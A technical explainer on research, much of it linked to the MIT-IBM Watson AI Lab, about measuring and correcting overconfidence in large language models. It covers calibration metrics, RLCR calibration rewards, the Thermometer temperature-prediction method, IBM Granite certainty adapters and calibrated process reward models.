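# MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab research on calibration and uncertainty in large language models

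## Overconfidence in language models and how calibration is measured

The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab is a joint research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM. It opened on MIT's campus in 2017, and IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years, according to MIT News' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence* (2017). On 29 April 2026 it became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its AI programme, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026).

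Some of the Lab's research concerns confidence, the probability that a system assigns to its own answer being right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to set this probability too high. A doctor who sees "95% sure" beside an answer has little reason to check it, and if such answers are right only half the time, the doctor would be better off without the figure.

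Between 2024 and 2026, the Lab's researchers and their MIT colleagues worked on this problem in four projects. Thermometer (2024) predicts how much to correct a model's confidence on a task without labelled answers. In 2025, IBM used that method to build certainty ratings for its Granite models. Another 2025 project corrected the scores that one model gives to the steps of another model's reasoning. In 2026, researchers used disagreement between different models to catch errors that a single model makes with high confidence.

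### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of each answer letter serves as the model's confidence in that answer, so if B gets 0.8, the confidence in B is 80%.

Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. The Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

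Researchers can also ask the model for its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "highly likely" that they convert into a number. A hybrid method shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of the token "true". These methods can give widely different figures for the same model and the same answer, so a claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete without the method used to measure its confidence.

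### Measuring the gap

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the right one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

so that of all answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. No finite test can check this for every value of $p$, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, point out. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

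$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. In the 90% bin, 42 answers are right, so accuracy is 70% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. In the 60% bin, 22 are right, so accuracy is 55% and the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

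If a system gives the same 100 answers but attaches 64% confidence to every one, its ECE is 0, because 64 of them are right. However, those scores don't help anyone tell which 36 are wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, note the same problem with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%.

The constant system cannot rank its answers by how likely they are to be wrong. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random uncertainty scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor ranking. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better.

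| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to the first 60, 60% to the other 40 | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 64% to all | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 70% to the first 60, 55% to the other 40 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |

The last row shows the original system after post-hoc calibration, which adjusts the confidence scores without changing the model. The scores now match the accuracy, but they rank the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. This kind of correction cannot improve how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

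All of these scores also depend on the questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that reported between 85% and 100% confidence on almost every question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, it was right 91% of the time and its ECE was 0.09. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it was right 12% of the time and its ECE was 0.88. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both. The ECE was low on CommonsenseQA because the questions were easy enough that the model's accuracy happened to be close to the confidence it always reported.

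### Why models become overconfident

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pre-training fits a base model to a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards it for responses that people prefer.

By 2023 researchers had evidence that calibration worsens after pre-training. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration generally improved as base models grew and trained for longer. Instruction-tuning LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, made its calibration worse, and more so when another model had written the training examples. RLHF did little further harm in their tests. Tian and colleagues, however, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in the larger Llama-70B. They also found that asking the chatbots of the day to state their confidence in words was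 a partial remedy. The stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often with half the ECE.

In 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues offered an explanation for how pre-training can produce calibrated models. Pre-training lowers a loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose that, across some group of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving probability away from the top answer on those questions would lower the loss, so thorough training should already have done so. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated, with answers grouped by meaning, exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower the loss. The rest of the argument, which is partly conjecture, assumes that pre-training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn,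 and that these are easy to learn when the model can predict, before its first token, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward and has no such loss, or when a model reasons at length before answering, since it cannot then predict its final answer at the start. More than 650 evaluations on mathematical and factual questions supported this. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through grade-school maths problems were instead underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

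The evidence is less clear on which later stage of training harms calibration. In one family of models built on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version with only supervised instruction tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on human preferences made it poorly calibrated. Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. However, the two groups used different models and measures of confidence, and a single model family is weak evidence.

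Newer models show the same overall pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Putting the question in the chat format that tuned models normally use added another 0.027 to ECE. The size of the effect varied widely. With both changes, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Explicitly asking the tuned models for their confidence did not close the gap with the base models.

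They also found that presenting an answer as the model's own reply is one cause of overconfidence. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once in the user's message, and asked for its confidence in the answer as a percentage. Confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked, and required no retraining.

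### Putting calibration into the reward

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, go through a further stage of reinforcement learning. The standard reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" gets no more than a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than admitting uncertainty.

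Damani and colleagues changed the reward with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which comes from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*. The paper lists only MIT as an affiliation, but its acknowledgements name the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab as a funder, alongside a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Jacob Andreas, one of the senior authors, now co-leads AI research at the renamed Lab, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing.

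The model must output an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. At $p = 0.6$, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.20. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

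That second property fails if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier term. An answer with a 25% chance of being right then has a negative expected reward, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence does better. In a toy guessing task, the logarithmic version settled on an invalid answer with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. The Brier version kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On a realistic task, the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way, though it scored slightly worse than the Brier version.

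For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After each answer, the model wrote what might be wrong with it and then gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The main baseline was a post-hoc classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the conventionally trained model's answers were right.

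| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other test sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

MIT EECS reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model. The table supports this only for unfamiliar questions, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, ECE fell because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%; a model with 63% accuracy that reports 100% confidence every time has an ECE of 0.37. Repeat runs from two other starting models showed almost no change on unfamiliar questions. The stronger finding is that the right-or-wrong reward left the model unable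 to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct on either kind of question.

RLCR greatly reduces calibration error, but the advertised cut of "up to 90 percent" matches its result on the training task. On the six other datasets, it cuts the error by a little over half compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

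RLCR's advantage over the classifier is less clear. The two perform similarly on HotpotQA, and RLCR does better mainly at ranking answers to unfamiliar questions. When the researchers trained on 15,000 maths problems instead, both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths questions, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A variant of RLCR that was first trained on 500 written analyses caught up with the classifier, but its accuracy on non-maths questions was 44%, against 51% for plain RLCR. The researchers recovered most of that loss by adding a line to the prompt. RLCR still needs less compute, because the classifier requires running a second large model for every answer.

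Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high on unfamiliar tasks, and averages hide how much it varies between tasks. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA, nearly all from confidence that was too high. Its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.30, mostly from confidence that was too low, and far worse than the 0.09 of the model that always reported full confidence.

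## Thermometer: predicting a calibration setting for tasks without labelled answers

RLCR works during training, so it cannot help someone who has a finished model and cannot retrain it. Thermometer is a post-hoc method for that situation, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small second network to estimate how much to raise or lower the model's confidence on each new task. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) presented *Thermometer* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Four of the six authors list the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab as their affiliation, and the Lab funded part of the work.

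### Temperature scaling

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible next token. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $\tau$, the temperature, and then converts the results into probabilities in the usual way:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the scores for options A to D are 4, 2, 1 and 0. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and A gets a probability of 83%. A temperature of 2 halves them to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and A gets 58%. Dividing the scores by a positive temperature never changes their order, so A is still the top answer and accuracy stays the same. A temperature below 1 raises confidence.

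To choose the temperature, developers take questions $x_n$ with known right answers $y_n$ and look for the value that gives those answers the highest probability:

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \; -\sum_{n} \log p(y_n \mid x_n; \tau)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best temperature, the average raw score of the right answers equals the average score expected under the model's own probabilities. In an overconfident model the expected average is too high, and raising the temperature lowers it. Because the temperature is a single number, fitting it can enforce only this one condition on the task as a whole.

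The formula requires the right answers, which new tasks often lack. MIT News' *Method prevents an AI model from being overconfident about wrong answers* gives the example of a company that wants a model to answer customers' questions about a new product. Reusing a temperature from another task is risky because the size of the error depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a model's token probabilities had similar errors, it would need a temperature above 1 on the hard tasks and below 1 on the easiest ones. *BAS* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models' self-reported confidence had an ECE near zero on medical exam questions, but that the models were severely overconfident in more challenging settings.

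### Predicting the temperature

A language model condenses the whole prompt into a list of numbers just before it scores the possible next tokens. In LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the list has 4,096 entries. Thermometer is a network that takes this list as input and outputs one positive number, its temperature estimate for that question. It has about six million weights, less than a thousandth of the chatbot's size. Its input doesn't include the right answer, so it can run on unlabelled questions.

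Training does require right answers, but they come from other tasks. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the training tasks at random and draw 128 of its labelled questions.
2. Run Thermometer on each question and average the 128 estimates into one temperature, $\hat{\tau}$.
3. Divide the language model's scores on all 128 questions by $\hat{\tau}$ and compute the loss.
4. Adjust Thermometer's weights to reduce the loss, leaving the language model's weights fixed.

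The loss is

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{128} \log p(y_n \mid x_n; \hat{\tau}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{B}\,\log \text{Gamma}(\hat{\tau};\, 1.25,\, 4),$$

where $B$ is the number of batches in the training data. The first term is the same as in ordinary temperature scaling. The second is a prior, a mild preference for plausible temperatures. This Gamma distribution, with shape 1.25 and scale 4, peaks at a temperature of 1, which expresses a belief that the model is already reasonably calibrated. Its standard deviation is about 4.5, so the belief is weak. (The paper's displayed objective gives the prior term the opposite sign, which would reward implausible temperatures, but its training algorithm has the sign shown above.) The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.01. Setting it to 1 made calibration worse, and removing the prior made training unstable.

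The method relies on the model's internal activations containing some information about the type of question and how overconfident the model tends to be on such questions. On the MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 exam subjects, the predicted temperatures were close to those fitted using each subject's labels. On the more varied BIG-bench tasks, the predicted and fitted temperatures were still correlated, with a few outliers.

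The group had built a similar add-on before. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022) attached a small network to the intermediate layers of a trained classifier to estimate uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. The group later criticised evidential deep learning, a related family of methods that train a single network to report this kind of uncertainty. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) concluded that these methods quantify uncertainty poorly even when they perform well in applications.

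### Using it on a new task

On a new task, Thermometer averages its estimates over the $N$ unlabelled questions available and applies the result to every question in the task. With few questions, this average may lie far from the one that the whole task would give. Shen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - 2/N^2$, the error is no larger than

$$\frac{4}{3}\,C\,\frac{\log N}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{2V \log N}{N}},$$

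where $C$ is the largest estimate the network can produce and $V$ is the variance of its estimates between questions. The second term dominates as $N$ grows, and it roughly halves between 16 and 128 questions. In practice very few questions were enough. ECE on MMLU was 0.081 with a temperature estimated from one question, 0.074 with 16 and 0.078 with 128, and these differences are within the noise. The proof assumes that the sample comes from the same source as the questions that follow, so a temperature estimated in one month may not suit what users ask in the next.

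For free-form questions, the model writes a short answer and then judges whether it is correct, with "yes" and "no" as the options. Thermometer calibrates the probabilities of those two options.

To train on such questions, Shen and colleagues had to decide automatically which answers were right. They counted an answer as correct if it shared any word sequence with the reference answer, even a single word. A wrong answer could pass this lenient test by sharing a common word with the reference. A calibrated 80% in these experiments therefore means an 80% chance that the yes-or-no verdict agrees with the word-overlap test, not necessarily an 80% chance that the answer is true.

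### What the experiments found

For MMLU, the researchers trained Thermometer on 56 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on each of the 57. They did the same with 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, which range from arithmetic to detecting logical fallacies. For free-form answers, they used MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets, training on six and testing on six others. Besides LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, they tested FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

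Two comparisons matter most. The "borrowed" temperature is a single value tuned on the labelled training tasks and applied unchanged to the test task. The "own labels" temperature is tuned on the test task's correct answers, so it gives roughly the best result possible with one temperature per task.

| Average ECE | Uncalibrated | Borrowed temperature | Thermometer | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
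| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

With LLaMA-2-Chat, Thermometer reduced calibration error on all 57 MMLU subjects. Much of the improvement, however, comes from simply lowering confidence, and the exact amount matters less. The borrowed temperature achieves about three quarters of Thermometer's gain on MMLU and nine tenths of it on MRQA, where the difference between the two is within the noise. The two methods tie on BIG-bench with LLaMA-2-Chat. Thermometer's clearest advantage on varied tasks is with FLAN-T5-XL on BIG-bench, where it beat the borrowed temperature on 20 of the 23 tasks.

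Other label-free methods did worse on MMLU. Asking LLaMA-2-Chat to state its confidence gave an ECE of 0.315, higher than with no correction. Tian and colleagues had found that this approach helped the chatbots they tested. Reordering the answer options and averaging the results gave 0.196, but this requires running the model several times per question, while Thermometer slows the model by about 0.5%.

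Temperatures predicted from a small model also improved the calibration of larger models in the same family. Those from LLaMA-2-Chat 7B worked for the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on MMLU, and those from FLAN-T5-XL worked for related models with 11 and 20 billion parameters. This saves computation because only the small model has to process the training questions.

For anyone deciding whether to adopt Thermometer, the most useful result may be that ordinary temperature scaling matched it on MMLU once about thirty labelled questions per subject were available. Thermometer is therefore most useful where labelling that many questions per task is impractical, either because right answers are hard to get or because there are too many tasks.

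### Whether it works on any task

The paper's subtitle is *Towards Universal Calibration for Large Language Models*. Shen told MIT News that, with enough training tasks, Thermometer "should be able to generalize well across any new task", but Soumya Ghosh, the senior author, said that getting it to work on any task was an aspiration and that "we are not quite there yet."

Some of the paper's evidence supports Shen. Error on MMLU fell sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, then more slowly as it rose to 56. A Thermometer trained on BIG-bench also improved calibration on MMLU, and one trained on MMLU improved calibration on BIG-bench. But both benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, and the tie on BIG-bench suggests that predicting a temperature becomes harder as tasks grow less alike.

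A later study gives more reason for caution about applying temperatures to very different tasks. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (August 2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues fitted temperatures on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset, and applied them to multiple-choice exam questions. ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251 on a version of Llama 3.1 and from 0.058 to 0.095 on Vicuna-7B, but fell on OLMo-2 and Mistral-7B. With temperatures fitted on exam questions, ECE was below 0.06 on all four models. So a temperature fitted on a very different dataset can make calibration worse, which supports Thermometer's premise that each task needs its own temperature. Jin and colleagues did not test Thermometer, so it remains unknown whether its predicted temperatures would still work across the same change of task.

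Their own solution, CALM, retrains the model to spread its probability more widely while still fitting the training data. Trained on Alpaca, it reached an ECE between 0.04 and 0.11 on the exam questions. Accuracy fell only slightly on three models, but dropped from 60% to 52% on Mistral-7B. When labelled exam questions were available, plain temperature scaling gave lower ECE than CALM on all four models.

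In a second study, *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked at confidence that models state in words. They used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on about 14,000 maths problems. ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.080 on other competition maths problems, but only from 0.873 to 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They then adapted the model to the factual questions without labels, by sampling 32 answers to each question and training the stated confidence towards the share of samples that agreed, which reduced ECE to 0.290.

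Zhang and colleagues describe transfer as poor in both directions, but their own figures show better transfer from factual questions to maths. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B on factual questions reduced its ECE on competition maths from 0.383 to 0.103, slightly lower than the 0.131 it reached after training on maths. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a clearer divide between two groups of tasks. Training a model to state its confidence on reasoning tasks helped on other reasoning tasks, and the same was true among tasks that involve retrieving or copying information. Training across the two groups made both calibration and accuracy worse.

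These two studies changed the model itself, so they do not show that Thermometer would fail in the same way. But they make it less plausible that adding training tasks will be enough, unless those tasks include the kind of question the model will face.

### Whether it works on any model

Thermometer also depends on the model it was trained with. It needs internal numbers from that model or a smaller relative, and companies that sell access to a model generally do not provide these numbers. A different model family needs a new Thermometer. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, October 2026) drops Thermometer from its baselines for this reason, and because it is unclear how to apply it to labels that span several tokens.

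Their own calibrator, CalibFormer, uses only the model's output probabilities and a few labelled examples in the prompt. It checks how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy on those examples and adjusts the confidence of the next answer accordingly. After training on three models and ten tasks, it also worked on models and tasks outside its training set. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five to eight randomly chosen examples, it cut average ECE from 0.122 to 0.045. Fitting temperatures on the same examples gave an ECE of 0.067 to 0.082. On three other models, CalibFormer's ECE was lower when it predicted confidence directly (0.054) than when it predicted a temperature (0.075). However, it handles only classification, and it needs labelled examples, which Thermometer was designed to do without.

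Shen and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, and the evidence from newer models concerns related methods. IBM adapted Thermometer to a later model family, Granite, to produce certainty ratings. Ordinary temperature scaling still works well when labels exist. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), it lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.136 to 0.027.

With newer models, Thermometer also has a competitor that needs no labelled tasks. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on base models being well calibrated. It chooses the temperature that brings a tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model, using only questions on which the two give the same answer. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the tuned model is right, and including those questions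 makes the temperature too high.

On Gemma 3 12B, this lowered average ECE across the MMLU subjects from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for temperatures fitted with labels. It also worked with an unrelated base model. Using Gemma's base version to calibrate GPT-4o on medical questions lowered ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. Luo and colleagues did not compare against methods that train an extra network, such as Thermometer.

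### What one temperature per task cannot do

Even a perfect temperature would leave most of the ranking of answers within a task as it was. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}$$

A larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't affect the ranking of answers by confidence or the AUROC. This applies to the yes-or-no format that Thermometer uses for all free-form answers.

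With four options, changing the temperature can change the order of questions ranked by confidence, but only when their confidence is similar and their scores are spread differently. For example, one question might have scores of 4, 3, −5 and −5, and another 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their top answers get 73% and 80%. At a temperature of 2, they get 61% and 54%, so the order flips, because the second question has three lower-scoring options that all gain probability. There is no reason to expect such flips to favour the right answers. Thermometer can improve the ranking when a user pools answers from several tasks, because it lowers confidence more on tasks where the model is more overconfident.

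Shen told MIT News that the aim was a "clear signal" of whether a response is accurate. The method provides something closer to a warning about the task. If a model answers 60% of a set of legal questions correctly but its confidence averages 90%, a good temperature lowers that average to about 60%. The user then knows to be careful with legal questions, but a wrong answer that had higher confidence than most correct answers before the correction will usually still have higher confidence afterward.

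For MMLU, Shen and colleagues also report the average negative log-likelihood, the quantity that temperature scaling minimises, which gives an idea of how much uncertainty remains. Giving 25% to each of the four options would score 1.386. Uncalibrated LLaMA-2-Chat scored 1.760, which is worse. Thermometer lowered this to 1.220, and temperatures fitted using all the correct answers lowered it only slightly further, to 1.205.

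## Calibrated scores in use: Granite certainty ratings and reasoning budgets

Calibration is useful when a person or a program acts on the score. IBM's certainty ratings let software hold back a Granite model's doubtful answers, and corrected scores for reasoning steps help determine how many attempts a system should make at each problem.

### Granite's certainty ratings

Granite is IBM's family of open language models. The certainty rating comes from a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that gives an existing model a new skill. The model card for the 2025 version, *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, lists IBM Research as the developer. Its author, Kristjan Greenewald, also worked on Thermometer and listed the Lab as his affiliation on the reasoning paper discussed below.

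IBM trained a calibrator with the Thermometer method, which rescales token probabilities, and then trained the adapter to imitate that calibrator, using 20 datasets that include reading comprehension, maths word problems and medical exam questions. With the adapter, a developer adds a short marker after an answer and the model writes a certainty rating at one of ten levels, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. If the developer puts the marker straight after the question instead, the model rates how likely it is to answer correctly before it writes an answer.

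*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) includes the adapter in a set of five "intrinsics", capabilities that a program can call through a stable interface however they are implemented. The other four serve systems that answer from retrieved documents, for example by adding citations or flagging likely hallucinations.

Calling an ordinary adapter in the middle of a conversation is slow because the adapter changes the weights that produced the model's stored intermediate results for earlier tokens. The model then has to process the whole conversation again before it can rate the last answer. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) applies the added weights only to tokens after the call, so the adapter can reuse the stored results. In the paper's timing tests, the checking step ran up to 35 times faster.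 The whole exchange speeds up less, because the model still has to write the answer.

IBM tested the ratings on MMLU, which was not in the training data. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.064 with the adapter and 0.20 without it. In the worst subject, ECE was 0.10 with the adapter and 0.60 without it. The worst case matters to anyone who cannot control which subjects users ask about.

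IBM describes the MMLU evaluation as an out-of-distribution test, but the training data included other multiple-choice exams, so MMLU was a new dataset more than a new kind of question. IBM also reports only ECE, which does not show whether the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

### Acting on a rating

IBM Research suggests using the ratings for routing, though it had not implemented this. If a rating fell below a chosen threshold, the system would withhold the answer or send the question to a larger model.

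Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and rates 400 of its answers at 85%, 300 at 65% and 300 at 35%. If the ratings are calibrated, 340 + 195 + 105 = 640 answers are right, an accuracy of 64%. Withholding the 300 lowest-rated answers raises accuracy to about 76% (535 of 700), but 105 of the withheld answers are right. If a larger model can answer 60% of the 300 withheld questions correctly, forwarding them to it gives 715 right answers out of 1,000.

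The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, showing an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$. This threshold is 50% for $k = 1$ and 75% for $k = 3$, and the 75% threshold would leave only the top group of 400. Applying this rule requires calibrated scores, not just a good ranking, because the threshold is a probability.

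The arithmetic also depends on the ratings being calibrated for the user's own questions. If answers rated 85% are right only 65% of the time, accuracy after withholding the lowest group is 65% instead of 76%.

IBM released the 2025 adapter as an experiment and did not recommend it for real deployments. Its ratings are valid only for answers from Granite 3.2 8B Instruct. They describe groups of answers, so the answer to a single question designed to trip the model up may get a surprising rating. "I don't know" gets a low rating because it isn't the correct answer, even when it is the appropriate reply. When the model answers from documents, a high rating does not mean the documents support the answer, since the rating also reflects what the model already knows.

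IBM has since softened its warnings about deployment. Its *Granite Core Library* offers uncertainty adapters for Granite 4.0 Micro and three sizes of Granite 4.1, and the library's card has no warning against deployment. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* presents the same library as a tool for common business workflows. However, IBM's *Granite Switch 4.1 8B Preview*, released on 5 May 2026, which combines 12 adapters with a base model, is still a preview. IBM tells deployers to test the adapters on their own use case before production, and recommends the uncertainty adapter for judging confidence "on important decisions".

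The MMLU results above are for the Granite 3.2 adapter. Because a rating is specific to one model, these results do not apply to Granite 4.1 or to the newer family described in IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*.

### Scoring partial solutions

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of another model's reasoning, so it can evaluate an incomplete solution. Developers use PRMs to get better answers through more computation. In best-of-N, a language model writes N full solutions and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In beam search, the system extends several partial solutions one step at a time and drops the lowest-scoring ones after each step.

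Both methods need only the order of the scores, so calibration doesn't affect which solution they pick. Calibration matters when a system uses the score as the chance of reaching a correct final answer to decide how many attempts to make or when to give up. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that PRM scores often overestimate this chance, especially with weak language models and hard problems. Two of the five authors list the Lab as an affiliation, and the Lab funded part of the work.

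To estimate the true chance of success, they had a language model write eight solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH training set. They then cut each solution off after every step, had the model finish it eight times from that point, and counted the correct final answers. If three of the eight completions are right, the estimated chance is 37.5%. This number depends on which model finishes the solution, and an off-the-shelf PRM doesn't receive that information.

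Temperature scaling could not correct the scores well. A PRM chooses between two options, "good" and "bad", so a higher temperature can lower a score of 90% towards 50% but never below it, even when the true chance of success is 10%. Two other standard methods, isotonic regression and histogram binning, can go below 50% because they replace a score with the success rate observed at similar scores. But they make the same correction to any two partial solutions with the same score. Park and colleagues found that such methods often helped with the weakest model, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but typically failed on AIME, a harder mathematics exam.

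Their own method retrains a small part of the PRM, so the correction can depend on the type of problem and how far the solution has got. The new version outputs three numbers instead of one: the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, which the true chance should exceed nine times out of ten. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $\hat{r}$ and an estimated chance $\tilde{p}$, the training loss is

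$$\beta \cdot \max(0,\; \tilde{p} - \hat{r}) \;+\; (1-\beta)\cdot \max(0,\; \hat{r} - \tilde{p}).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for a prediction that is too high is nine times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount, so training lowers the prediction. Using only eight completions lowers it further. If the true chance is exactly 50%, two or fewer completions will be correct about 14% of the time by chance, and the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 25%.

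### From a score to a number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To have at least one success with probability $C$, a system needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

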